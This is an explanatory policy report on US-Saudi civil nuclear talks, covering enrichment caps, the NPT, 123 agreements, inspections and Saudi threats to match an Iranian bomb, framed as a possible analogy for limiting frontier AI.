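# Saudi Arabia's insistence on uranium enrichment in talks with the United States, and what it suggests about limits on frontier AI

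## What is uranium enrichment, and what did the United States ask Saudi Arabia to give up?

Saudi Arabia and the United States negotiated over civil nuclear cooperation for more than a decade. Saudi Arabia wanted access to American reactors, fuel and technology for a planned nuclear power programme. The United States wanted, among other things, a binding promise that the kingdom would not enrich uranium, because the process that makes reactor fuel can also make the core of a bomb. Saudi Arabia refused, and the agreement the two governments signed in July 2026 leaves open a path to enrichment. Some proposals for governing AI would have states limit or give up the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The nuclear talks show how one wealthy government responded to a roughly similar request over many years.

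### Enrichment levels and the work behind them

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238, and only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Because the two isotopes are almost identical chemically, plants separate them by weight. They turn the uranium into a gas and spin it through successive stages of centrifuges, and each stage passes on gas with a little more uranium-235.

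The level to which a plant enriches uranium determines what the uranium can be used for and how much work remains before it is fit for a weapon. The enrichment percentage is a misleading guide to that remaining work. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculated how much of the total effort a country has already spent by the time it has ordinary reactor fuel. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) gives the share for uranium enriched to 20 percent.

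| Share of uranium-235 | Use | Share of the work to weapons grade already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium, as mined | None |
| 3 to 5 percent | Fuel for most power reactors | About 71 percent (at 5 percent) |
| Up to 20 percent | Some research reactors and advanced designs | About 90 percent (at 20 percent) |
| 90 percent and above | Weapons, and a few research reactors | All |

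The early stages take so much work because they process so much material. One tonne of natural uranium shrinks to 120 or 130 kilograms by the time it is power-reactor fuel, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry reference page, so later stages have far less to process. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, also uses the 20 percent line, calling uranium at or above it "highly enriched". A bomb can be made with uranium enriched to less than 90 percent, but it would be heavier or weaker.

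This is why negotiators argue over caps. A plant that stops at 5 percent has about 29 percent of the work left, compared with about 10 percent for one that stops at 20 percent. Raising the cap from 5 to 20 percent therefore removes around two thirds of the remaining work, though the comparison is rough because the two shares come from separate calculations. Both levels appear in the 2026 agreement, 5 percent at first and possibly 20 percent later.

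A cap also leaves a plant capable of making weapons material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that once a country has mastered centrifuges, it can rearrange the same machines to produce either fuel or weapons material. Centrifuges are also easy to hide. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the Saudi agreement, notes that they fit in small or underground sites, and that Iran and North Korea have shown how hard such sites are to find. A government worried about weapons may therefore prefer no plant at all to one with a good cap. The same worry applies to reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, which is the other route to bomb material. American policy usually treats enrichment and reprocessing together.

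### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids and what it protects

Saudi Arabia joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1988. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Under Article II, as reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, all other parties undertake not to make nuclear weapons, acquire them or seek help in making them. Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Neither article contains the word "enrichment".

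Governments disagree about whether the right to nuclear energy in Article IV includes a right to make the fuel. Under the article's first paragraph, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II. Under the second, parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

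The phrase "right to enrich" covers several different claims. The most modest is that a state may enrich uranium without breaking the treaty. Mark Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years, finds good support for this claim in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026). He reports that American negotiators in the 1960s told other governments that the treaty did not prohibit enrichment under safeguards, and that the Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. The United States drafted the text jointly with the Soviet Union, so these statements are good evidence of what it permits.

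The negotiating record is evidence against a more ambitious claim, that states which own the technology must share it. Some governments tried to write an entitlement to fuel-cycle technology into the treaty, but their amendments failed. The United States also made clear at the time that "fullest possible exchange" would not override its export controls. A third claim, which Iran presses hardest, is that sanctions and attacks on a nuclear programme violate the owner's treaty rights. Goodman answers that a state loses the presumption of peaceful purpose once it breaks its safeguards obligations, as the IAEA's board found that Iran had.

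Others read the treaty more restrictively than Goodman does. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, deny that it contains such a guarantee. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, the American representative called such rights "imaginary", according to a commentary on Energy Central. This contradicts 1968 less than it seems to, because a treaty can leave an activity lawful without guaranteeing a right to it.

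Saudi Arabia can legally enrich uranium under safeguards, as the Arms Control Association concedes, but it cannot demand that anyone help. The United States asked it to renounce enrichment as a condition of American cooperation, which is more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. One reason to want more is Article X, which lets a party leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state could build an enrichment plant in full compliance with the treaty, then withdraw and keep the plant.

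### The legal minimum: section 123

American law sets its own conditions. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids major nuclear exports, such as reactors and their fuel, until the buyer's government has concluded an agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement. The statute, printed in GovInfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, lists nine criteria for such agreements. They fall into four groups:

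- Inspection and peaceful use. The partner keeps safeguards on everything it receives for as long as it holds it, accepts IAEA safeguards on all its other peaceful nuclear material too (if it is a state without nuclear weapons), and uses nothing it receives for explosives or any other military purpose.
- Custody. The partner guards the material physically and passes nothing on to a third party without American consent.
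- Consent over sensitive steps. The partner does not enrich or reprocess material covered by the agreement without prior American approval, and stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in places that the United States has approved in advance.
- Reach and remedy. The same conditions follow any plant or material that the partner produces with sensitive American technology. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards, the United States may demand its exports back.

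The president can exempt an agreement from any criterion, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution approving it. An agreement that meets all nine criteria takes effect without a vote after 90 days of continuous session, unless Congress enacts a resolution against it.

None of the nine criteria bans enrichment, as the Congressional Research Service primer *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) states explicitly. The law does give Washington a consent right, but only over material that the United States supplied and material that a partner used in or made with American-supplied facilities or material. On the wording of the statute, that right would not apply if Saudi Arabia mined its own uranium and enriched it in centrifuges that it had built itself or bought from a non-American supplier.

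### The gold standard

The gold standard closes that gap. It is a binding promise, written into the 123 agreement, not to enrich or reprocess at all, no matter who supplied the uranium or the machines. The United Arab Emirates made this promise in 2009, agreeing that it "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". If the Emirates broke the promise, the United States could end cooperation and require the return of what it had supplied. The nickname came from a State Department spokesman, P. J. Crowley, at a press briefing in 2010.

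Strictly, the term means the ban on enrichment and reprocessing. Members of Congress often use it to mean the ban plus the Additional Protocol, a wider inspection agreement, because the Emirati text requires both. The difference matters because a government could accept the ban and refuse the protocol, or the reverse.

The gold standard is policy and has never been law. Richard Nephew (2026), a former American negotiator on Iran, describes section 123 in *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* as a minimum that successive governments added to. After the discovery of secret programmes in Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004, the United States tried to persuade the other main exporting countries to stop all transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. They agreed only to looser criteria. The United States then pursued the stricter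 terms in its own agreements, where it could set the conditions but risked losing the customer.

That last risk is the main argument against the policy. Tubb (2018), in *U.S. Shouldn’t Hold to Strict "Gold Standard" on Saudi Nuclear Deal*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that the name wrongly implies that every other agreement is deficient, and that a partner put off by the demand may turn away from American trade altogether. That partner would then owe the United States none of the nine guarantees. Gilinsky and Sokolski (2019), in *The Nonproliferation Gold Standard*, answered the same complaint about the name from an Obama administration official by arguing that the other arrangements really are less protective. They are right about that, because a consent right does not cover a plant that a country builds with its own technology. Tubb's commercial objection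 still stands, but its strength depends on whether a given customer has another supplier.

### What inspectors can see, with and without the Additional Protocol

Every state without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement formally covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory, but Kerr and Nikitin explain that in practice the agency can inspect and monitor only the facilities and activities that the government has declared. Routine inspections take place where there is nuclear material to count. Inspectors check the declared stock against the accounting records and look for anything missing.

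That works well against a state that diverts uranium from a known plant, but badly against one that builds a secret plant, as the IAEA learned in the early 1990s from the weapons programmes of Iraq and North Korea. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a model text completed in 1997 that states adopt voluntarily on top of their existing agreements. According to the Arms Control Association, it lets inspectors visit sites that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, research laboratories and uranium mines (ore does not count as nuclear material). They can ask for short-notice access to every facility at a site. The state must report more about its research and imports. Inspectors can also take environmental samples over a wide area and, most importantly for a case like this one, seek access to places the state never declared.

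The Protocol does not prohibit enrichment. Japan, for example, has it in force and runs centrifuges. A country could also, in principle, promise not to enrich uranium but refuse the Protocol, which would leave outsiders with rather poor means of checking that promise.

Section 123 does not require a partner to have an Additional Protocol. But under a law Congress passed in 2019, if the partner has none, the president must submit a report defending the agreement and wait 90 days before sending Congress the assessment that a new 123 agreement needs. By September 2026, 160 countries had signed an Additional Protocol, and 146 of these protocols were in force. Of the 25 partners with active 123 agreements that Kerr and Nikitin list, only Argentina and Brazil lacked a Protocol, and those two inspect each other through a joint agency.

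Saudi Arabia has accepted much less than this. It has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, but until 2024 it also had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the agreement's procedures for countries with very little nuclear material. It has no Additional Protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026).

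### The American request

The United States asked Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment and reprocessing and to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in May 2018 that the United States had told the Saudis it wanted a gold-standard agreement that would not permit them to enrich. An American letter of 4 September 2019 put the terms in writing: the kingdom would need an Additional Protocol, and would have to "forgo any enrichment and reprocessing for the term of the agreement". Such agreements, known as 123 agreements, usually run for thirty years. Gilinsky and Sokolski, who quote the letter, allow that this condition might cover only American-origin material and technology, but to them it sounded like a ban on all enrichment and reprocessing. In a nonbinding memorandum of 2008, the Saudi government had already stated its intent to rely on the international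 fuel market instead of enrichment and reprocessing. The United States now wanted a binding commitment. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the talks had made no significant progress, because the two governments still disagreed over these conditions.

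## What did Saudi Arabia say and do about enrichment during the talks?

Saudi Arabia came close to giving up enrichment only once, in a non-binding document in 2008. In formal talks from 2012 onwards it would not make that promise binding, and by 2019 its energy minister was saying publicly that the kingdom intended to enrich uranium. The United States made most of the later changes in position.

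### The 2008 memorandum

On 16 May 2008, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Saud al-Faisal, signed a memorandum on civil nuclear energy in Riyadh. In the preamble to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (U.S. Department of Energy scan), the Saudi government affirmed its intent to rely on the international fuel market "as an alternative to the pursuit of enrichment and reprocessing". The U.S. government affirmed its intent to support that market so that Saudi Arabia could count on a supply of fuel. Both governments also acknowledged the "essential role" of the Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia has still not concluded.

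The Bush administration presented the clause as a firmer commitment. The U.S. Department of State (2008), in *U.S.-Saudi Arabia Memorandum of Understanding on Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, told reporters that Saudi Arabia intended "to not pursue sensitive nuclear technologies", in direct contrast to Iran. The White House (2008) called it a sign of Saudi leadership as a "positive non-proliferation model for the region". But the clause is in the preamble, states only an intention, and carries no penalty, so a later Saudi government could change its mind without breaking any obligation.

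Leaked American cables suggest that the Saudis did not see the clause as a large concession. *Saudis* (2008), an April cable from the U.S. Embassy in Riyadh, reported that Prince Saud saw no difficulties with the draft, although Saudi technical experts were still studying it. In the same meeting, he objected to a request that the kingdom join the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led scheme for intercepting shipments of weapons materials. He asked why Saudi Arabia should accept in a bilateral agreement what it had already accepted in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and said that such matters belonged in multilateral agreements. His government endorsed the initiative six weeks later.

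According to the U.S. Department of State's June 2008 cable *Nuclear Cooperation with Saudi Arabia*, the memorandum resembled those the United States had already signed with Bahrain, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. So the fuel clause was probably American wording that several Arab governments accepted. The Emirates made the promise binding in 2009, but Saudi Arabia did not.

### Three pages of disagreement

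Formal negotiations began in 2012, when American officials gave the Saudis a draft containing the nine conditions that section 123 requires. GAO's *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation*, a 2020 report by Congress's audit office, contains the fullest account of what followed. The Saudis accepted "the vast majority" of the conditions, but about three pages of text remained open, including the Additional Protocol and limits on enrichment and reprocessing. American officials told GAO that the law requires some of the disputed provisions, so at that stage the Saudis were resisting part of the legal minimum as well as the gold standard. A second formal round in 2018 left the text unchanged. This account gives only the American side, because the Saudi ambassador did not answer GAO's request for interviews.

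The Saudi programme became more concrete between the two rounds of talks. In July 2017 the government approved a National Project for Atomic Energy, covering two large reactors, work on small ones and a study of fuel-cycle options. That October Hashim Yamani, head of the Saudi atomic energy agency, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that producing uranium was "our first step towards self-sufficiency in producing nuclear fuel". He did not specify whether the kingdom would enrich the uranium, Al Arabiya reported in *Saudi Arabia to extract uranium for a ‘self-sufficient’ nuclear program* (2017).

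In March 2018 the energy minister, Khalid al-Falih, was more explicit, saying that "it's not natural for us to bring enriched uranium from a foreign country" (Reif, 2018, *U.S.-Saudi Talks Begin on Nuclear Pact*). He also warned that the kingdom had other partners, and that without a deal the Americans would "lose the opportunity to influence the programme in a positive way" (Dalton, 2018, *Saudi Arabia Puts Pressure On US Over Deal For Nuclear Technology*).

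His successor, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, a half-brother of the crown prince, had just taken the job when he addressed an energy conference in September 2019. "We want to go for the full cycle," he said, and he listed producing uranium, enriching it and using it. El Gamal and Westall reported for Reuters that Saudi officials had said they would not sign a deal that ruled out future enrichment or reprocessing. The minister did not announce a plant or a date, and he said the kingdom was approaching its reactor programme "cautiously".

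The American demand was much less steady. Gilinsky and Sokolski recount that the Obama administration stopped insisting on the gold standard after other customers balked, and that the first Trump White House was initially ready to let the Saudis enrich. In May 2018, Pompeo demanded the full ban. In its letter of September 2019, the United States asked for a ban only for the term of the agreement, which GAO took as a sign that Washington might accept a temporary restriction. According to a 2024 analysis by Brookings, a Washington think tank, both administrations pressed for the gold standard and the Saudis "firmly and repeatedly rebuffed" them. The accounts differ on how hard the Americans pushed, but not on the Saudi refusal. The American demand had softened, hardened and softened again, so Saudi negotiators had good reason to wait.

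### From whether to enrich to who would run the plant

In January 2023 Prince Abdulaziz went further than he had in 2019. He told a mining conference in Riyadh that the kingdom would pursue "the entire nuclear fuel cycle", including low-enriched uranium and finished fuel, "both for our national use and of course, for export" (Caggiano 2023, *Saudi Arabia Aiming for Complete Nuclear Fuel Cycle*). The Saudi-owned daily Asharq Al-Awsat also reported his promise to work through joint ventures "with willing partners" and in line with international commitments (*Saudi Energy Minister*).

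The Biden administration took up the question that year as part of a larger bargain over recognition of Israel. It no longer insisted that Saudi Arabia renounce enrichment and was willing to consider a Saudi programme, which *Saudi Push for Enrichment Raises Concerns* (Davenport, 2023) described as a departure from long-standing policy. One option was a black-box plant, which Americans would build and run on Saudi soil so that Saudis did not get the technology. Another, according to a Reuters explainer carried by Dawn, was for Saudi Arabia to invest in an enrichment plant in the United States. Brookings recommended the second option, along with a moratorium of perhaps ten years on enrichment in the kingdom, after which the two governments would decide jointly whether to extend it.

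Saudi officials reportedly wanted the United States to build an enrichment plant in the kingdom. That was a more practical request than the "self-sufficiency" of 2017, because Saudi Arabia had no enrichment technology of its own. It was also a larger request, because the Saudi government had begun by refusing to rule out enrichment and was now asking the United States, which opposed it, to supply the plant.

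The talks continued after the Biden administration left office. In April 2025 the new American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said in Riyadh that there would "certainly be a 123 nuclear agreement", as the Saudi Gazette reported in *Saudi Arabia and US to sign civil nuclear energy cooperation agreement* (2025). On 18 November he and Prince Abdulaziz signed a joint declaration that negotiations were complete. The U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, *U.S. Energy Secretary and Saudi Arabia's Energy Minister Announce Deal* (2025), quotes Wright on a "firm commitment to nonproliferation". Neither the announcement nor the Saudi account, the Saudi Gazette's *Civil nuclear deal paves way for US reactor technology transfer* (2025), mentions enrichment. Wright said in an interview that the cooperation was "not about enrichment". Soon afterwards, Eid concluded in *As the Spotlight Fades* that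 the two sides had left the enrichment question unsettled and that the declaration was a placeholder.

From 2012 to the end of 2025, Saudi Arabia therefore would neither make a binding promise to forgo enrichment nor accept the Additional Protocol. Its stated goal changed from buying fuel abroad to making its own, and then to exporting it. The United States shifted on both points. On enrichment, it went from a permanent ban to a temporary one, and then to discussing a plant. In the same month as the declaration, the Trump administration told Congress that it would not require the Additional Protocol.

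### Does the kingdom have uranium worth enriching?

Saudi officials have most often argued that the country has its own uranium and should use it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that the kingdom held more than 5 percent of world reserves. S&P Global compared his figure with an estimate in leaked internal documents of about 90,000 tonnes, or roughly 1.4 percent of the world total.

Soon afterwards, Saudi Arabia supplied data for *Uranium 2022* (2023), an edition of the "Red Book", a survey that the Nuclear Energy Agency prepares jointly with the IAEA. A two-year field programme that began in March 2017 cost $37 million, drilled 1,467 holes and led to estimates for three areas.

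| Deposit | Uranium in the ground (tonnes) | Uranium per tonne of rock | What else is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghurayyah | 49,028 | 116 grams | Niobium, tantalum, zirconium, rare earths |
| Jabal Sayid | 14,135 | 415 grams | Thorium, niobium, rare earths |
| Thaniyat Turayf | 14,551 | About 80 grams | Phosphate |

All of this uranium is "inferred", meaning geologists have estimated it from limited sampling, and "unconventional", meaning a mine would normally recover it as a by-product. The kingdom reported no conventional uranium. According to the joint assessment, which Davenport quotes, mining the Saudi deposits would be "severely uneconomic".

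Saudi Arabia's estimated uranium deposits are large enough for a modest programme, but expensive to mine. The Russian supplier Rosatom, in *Money Flows Back Into Uranium* (2025), puts world demand at about 59,000 tonnes a year for 394 gigawatts of reactors, or about 150 tonnes per gigawatt. At that rate, the two planned Saudi reactors, which total 2.8 gigawatts, would need around 420 tonnes a year. The estimated deposits would last them well over a century if miners could recover all the uranium. But a mine at Ghurayyah, the largest deposit, would have to process at least 3.6 million tonnes of hard granite a year to produce that much.

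The finding could change. A company that mined Ghurayyah for niobium or rare earths, or Thaniyat Turayf for phosphate, might recover the uranium at a modest extra cost. Rosatom notes that the next edition of the Red Book raised the Saudi total because of Jabal Sayid. Yamani's October 2017 claim that the ore had "been proven to be economically efficient" was still premature, since the field programme had well over a year left to run.

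Even if Saudi ore were cheap, the kingdom could mine it without enriching it. Brookings proposed that the United States help Saudi Arabia build a conversion plant, which turns processed ore into the gas that centrifuges use. Saudi Arabia could then sell the gas, or send it to the United States for enrichment and take it back as fuel. Having domestic uranium is a reason to build a mine and perhaps a conversion plant, but it does not justify centrifuges on its own.

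One such premise is that the government wants a fuel supply nobody else can interrupt, in which case even expensive ore has value. Davenport observes that a country whose leaders have threatened to build nuclear weapons may find it hard to buy uranium abroad for enrichment. Mining its own uranium would solve that problem, but this independence also worries those who fear a weapons programme.

### Is there money in selling fuel?

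The export argument has some basis in the market. Russia still provided 20 percent of the enrichment services that American utilities bought in 2024, according to *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI. Western governments want to replace that supply, and a rich state willing to invest could fill part of the gap.

RUSI notes that a new enrichment plant takes years to build, even after regulators have approved it, and that companies in Europe and the United States are already expanding existing plants. Brookings called an early Saudi enrichment plant "a risky business decision", because it would have to win customers from several established and efficient operators. It would also have no customers at home until the mid-2030s, when the Nuclear Energy Agency expected the first Saudi power plant. Eid, who is otherwise sympathetic to the Saudi case, thinks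 the kingdom has enough ore for its own use but too little for export.

Saudi officials sought an enrichment plant at home, although the American alternative, a stake in a US-based enrichment company, would be a better way to make a profit. The stake could earn a return sooner and, depending on the terms, entitle the kingdom to a share of the enriched uranium. The officials' preference suggests that they valued the plant's location for reasons other than income.

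### Sovereignty and equal treatment

In December 2017, Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former intelligence chief and ambassador who then held no office, told Reuters that enrichment was "a sovereign issue." He said that world powers had let Iran enrich under the 2015 nuclear deal and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed everyone to do so. The New Arab reported the interview in *Riyadh has 'sovereign right' to enrich uranium, says Saudi prince*.

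Al-Falih (2018) was milder in the official *Statement of the Head of Delegation of The Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. He told the IAEA's general conference that the kingdom's fixed position was to balance states' nonproliferation duties against their rights to peaceful nuclear energy and to their own natural wealth. He also called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which would have to include Israel.

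The sovereignty argument does not depend on the price of uranium. It is a good argument against a permanent ban, which goes beyond the treaty, but it does not entitle the kingdom to American help. Eid reports that Riyadh regards the Emirati promise as a voluntary exception that should not become the regional rule. Relying on foreign fuel also carries a political risk. From fiscal year 2020 to 2025, Congress restricted Export-Import Bank support for nuclear exports to the kingdom until it met American conditions, so Saudi officials had some reason to expect suppliers to use fuel as leverage.

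Equality with Iran is more complicated than Prince Turki suggested. The 2015 deal capped Iranian enrichment at 3.67 percent for a limited time, and Iran applied the Additional Protocol's inspection rules as part of it. Equal treatment would have meant accepting the same inspections, which Saudi Arabia refused. Iran also had working centrifuges before the deal, so the negotiators were limiting an existing programme. In May 2018, after leaving the deal, the United States asked both countries to give up enrichment. Pompeo said that a ban was "all I've asked of Iran, as well", but Saudi Arabia still declined. It could fairly reply that Iran had not complied, and that a promise from Riyadh alone would leave the two states less equal than before.

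One person GAO interviewed suggested that the idea of a temporary ban for Saudi Arabia was a response to Saudi complaints about the Iran deal, because the deal's limits on Iran were temporary too.

Israel probably has about 80 nuclear warheads, according to Davenport, and the United States has tolerated them while asking Arab states to forgo even the fuel cycle. This supports the Saudi complaint of a double standard, but it justifies a fuel plant only if the plant is meant to offset a military advantage, which Saudi officials deny.

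South Korea's example supports the Saudi case less well. Its agreement with the United States never contained the gold standard, as Eid points out, but Washington withheld permission to enrich for more than twenty years. The same treatment would have given Saudi Arabia a formal right to enrich but no enrichment plant.

Sovereignty and equality explain Saudi conduct better than the two commercial reasons do. So does wanting the option to build a nuclear weapon, a reason officials prefer to state only in connection with Iran. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020) interpreted the kingdom's nuclear activities as a long-term hedge against an Iranian bomb. Such a hedge requires nuclear latency, the technical means to build a weapon without having built one, and a domestic enrichment plant under Saudi control would provide much of it. This interpretation is inferred from motive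 and public threats, and there is little physical evidence for it.

### What Saudi Arabia built, and what inspectors could see

Saudi Arabia had very little equipment for the full fuel cycle its ministers talked about. The Nuclear Energy Agency recorded in its 2022 survey that the kingdom had never produced any uranium and had no enrichment industry. The same entry says the kingdom had not yet decided how it would supply fuel to its planned reactors, which seems at odds with the ministers' speeches.

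Press reports in 2020 described a mill for processing uranium ore, built with Chinese help, and a second possible site that the government had not declared. Saudi officials denied the report about the mill. According to the Congressional Research Service, the kingdom would have had to declare the mill to the IAEA if it existed. The Arms Control Association finds no evidence that Saudi Arabia has violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

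Saudi Arabia's record on inspections is poorer. In 2005 the IAEA decided that its standard small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures, was too weak. It wrote a stricter version, but Saudi Arabia kept the old one. While the old protocol was in force, an Argentine company built a research reactor for the kingdom. The IAEA normally inspects a reactor during construction, and Davenport notes that the old protocol made it harder to verify the design. In September 2020 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the protocol was "not adequate".

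Saudi Arabia announced three years later that it would give up the protocol, and did so in 2024. This ended the suspension of a safeguards agreement the kingdom already had, though some accounts describe it as the kingdom's acceptance of comprehensive safeguards. It was the clearest Saudi concession during the talks, but the kingdom probably gave up little, because it could not have started the research reactor without fuller safeguards. As of September 2026 the reactor was complete but still had no fuel.

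An innocent explanation for the slow movement is that Saudi Arabia had almost no nuclear material and so saw little need for inspectors. That explanation fits the Additional Protocol less well. Saudi Arabia endorsed the protocol's purpose in 2008, and a government that planned only civilian enrichment could have answered much of the criticism by accepting it.

### Four bidders and no contract

Saudi ministers repeatedly suggested that they could buy reactors elsewhere, and American supporters of a deal gave the same warning. Energy Secretary Rick Perry told senators in March 2018 that Russia or China would win the work if Washington did not sign, and would require weaker safeguards. The embassy in Riyadh had made a similar prediction ten years earlier, naming Russia, France and China.

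Saudi Arabia had real bidders for its reactors. It asked companies for information in 2017 and invited technical bids in May 2022 for two reactors on the coast near Qatar and the Emirates. By July 2024 it had reportedly approved four bidders, none of them American: Rosatom, the China National Nuclear Corporation, EDF of France and the Korea Electric Power Corporation.

But Saudi Arabia did not carry out the threat. In 2017 it planned to award the contract by the end of 2018. It then extended the bidding several times, and it still had not chosen a builder when it signed the declaration with Wright in November 2025. Slow planning may explain part of the delay, but a government with a satisfactory alternative would have had little reason to spend thirteen years negotiating with the most demanding supplier. Perry told Congress that Saudi Arabia would need a 123 agreement even to buy the South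 Korean reactor, because it contained so much American technology.

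## What have Saudi leaders said about matching Iran?

Saudi energy ministers presented enrichment as a source of fuel and exports, but the crown prince and two foreign ministers said openly that the kingdom would respond in kind if Iran got a nuclear bomb. Commentators often merge these threats with a separate Saudi complaint that the kingdom should not have to give up enrichment while Iran keeps it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty permits Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium but forbids it to have nuclear weapons.

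### The threats and their conditions

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman made the best-known threat in remarks to the American network CBS, released on 15 March 2018. He said that Saudi Arabia did not want a bomb, but that if Iran built one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Arab News' *If Iran gets nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia will follow suit* (2018) also reports him saying that he called Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, "the new Hitler" because Khamenei wanted to expand. "Follow suit" leaves open whether the kingdom would build a weapon or get one from someone else.

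On 9 May 2018, the day after President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, CNN asked Adel al-Jubeir, then Saudi foreign minister, what Saudi Arabia would do if Iran restarted its nuclear programme. He answered that if Iran acquired "a nuclear capability", the kingdom would "do everything we can to do the same". Asked whether he meant that it would work to acquire its own, he replied, "That's what we mean." Arms Control Association's *White House Should State Opposition to Saudi Nuclear Weapons Threat* summarised this as a readiness to build weapons if Iran restarted its programme. The interviewer had set that condition, and al-Jubeir's answer narrowed it to Iran acquiring a nuclear capability.

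His successor, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, was less specific about the response. At a conference in Abu Dhabi on 11 December 2022, he said that "all bets are off" if Iran got "an operational nuclear weapon". According to *Saudi foreign minister* (World Policy Conference, 2022), a Reuters report, he expected Iran's Gulf Arab neighbours to shore up their security. They could do that in several ways without building a bomb.

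In a Fox News interview in September 2023, the crown prince returned to the subject and said that if Iran got a weapon, Saudi Arabia would "have to get one, for security reasons, for balancing ...". The Hill's *Saudi crown prince on Iran acquiring nuclear weapons* quotes him as adding, "but we don't want to see that." He also argued in the interview that nuclear weapons were pointless because no country could use one without going to war with the rest of the world. The two positions are compatible if he thinks a bomb is useful only for deterring another country that has one. At the United Nations that month, Prince Faisal called for a world free of nuclear weapons and for cooperation to prevent an arms race, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

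The three leaders set different conditions for matching Iran. Al-Jubeir's was "a nuclear capability", which a country can have without having a bomb, so on a loose reading Iran met it years ago. After the United States left the 2015 deal, Iran expanded its programme far beyond the deal's limits and accumulated uranium that was a short step from weapons grade. There is no public evidence that Saudi Arabia responded with a weapons programme. Either al-Jubeir meant an actual weapon or his government did not do what he had said it would. Prince Faisal's word "operational" is a much stricter condition, because it seems to exclude a crude device that Iran could not yet deliver. The crown prince's wording falls between the two.

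All four statements also imply that Saudi Arabia will not seek a bomb as long as Iran does not get one. This conditional promise is weaker than the one Saudi Arabia made when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains no exception for an Iranian weapon. Saudi Arabia would have to leave the treaty before it could lawfully match an Iranian bomb, as it told CBS it would.

### Equal enrichment and the 2015 deal

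The demand for equal enrichment is older than the CBS interview. Prince Turki al-Faisal, who held no office at the time, told the BBC in March 2015 that Saudi Arabia would want whatever Iran got from its ongoing talks with six major powers. He repeated the argument to Reuters in 2017. Serving ministers usually put the point more generally, as a matter of treaty rights.

The deal gave that argument a precise example. The UN Security Council had demanded for years that Iran suspend enrichment. In 2015 the major powers accepted that Iran would continue, with enrichment capped for fifteen years at 3.67 percent, a level used in ordinary power-reactor fuel. Saudi Arabia had no enrichment plant and had not defied any such demand, yet the United States was asking it to renounce the technology. To Saudi leaders, it could look as though Iran had gained by building enrichment plants before it negotiated.

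That complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it explains little about what Saudi Arabia wanted. If the aim had been to match Iran's enrichment level, Saudi demands should have risen when Iran went far past the 2015 deal's limit of 3.67 percent. They did not, and in 2023 the energy minister was still talking about low-enriched fuel. The deal seems to have mattered more as a precedent, because American negotiators could no longer say that Washington had never accepted enrichment in the Middle East. By September 2023, negotiators were discussing a compromise that could make Saudi Arabia the second country in the region, after Iran, "to openly enrich uranium", according to a press report in a Carnegie Endowment newsletter.

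Washington could meet the Saudi demand for equal enrichment by persuading Iran to stop enriching or by letting Saudi Arabia start. Persuading Iran to stop would also make an Iranian bomb less likely. A Saudi enrichment plant would leave that risk unchanged and give the kingdom part of what it would need to carry out its threat to build a bomb if Iran does.

### Could Saudi Arabia carry out the threat?

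To build and use a uranium bomb, a country must mill ore, convert it into gas, enrich the gas to weapons grade, make a warhead and have a way to deliver it. Saudi Arabia certainly has a way to deliver one and may have begun milling ore. There is no public evidence that it has taken the steps between, apart from one disputed report about conversion.

The missiles are the best-documented part. Saudi Arabia is believed to have bought its first intermediate-range ballistic missiles from China in 1987, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's country profile, *Saudi Arabia*. The Arms Control Association considers the Chinese missiles technically capable of carrying a nuclear warhead, and cites media reports that the kingdom now manufactures missiles with Chinese help. *The Status of the Front End of Saudi Arabia’s Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Stewart, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) describes a plant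 built for long-range, solid-propellant missiles.

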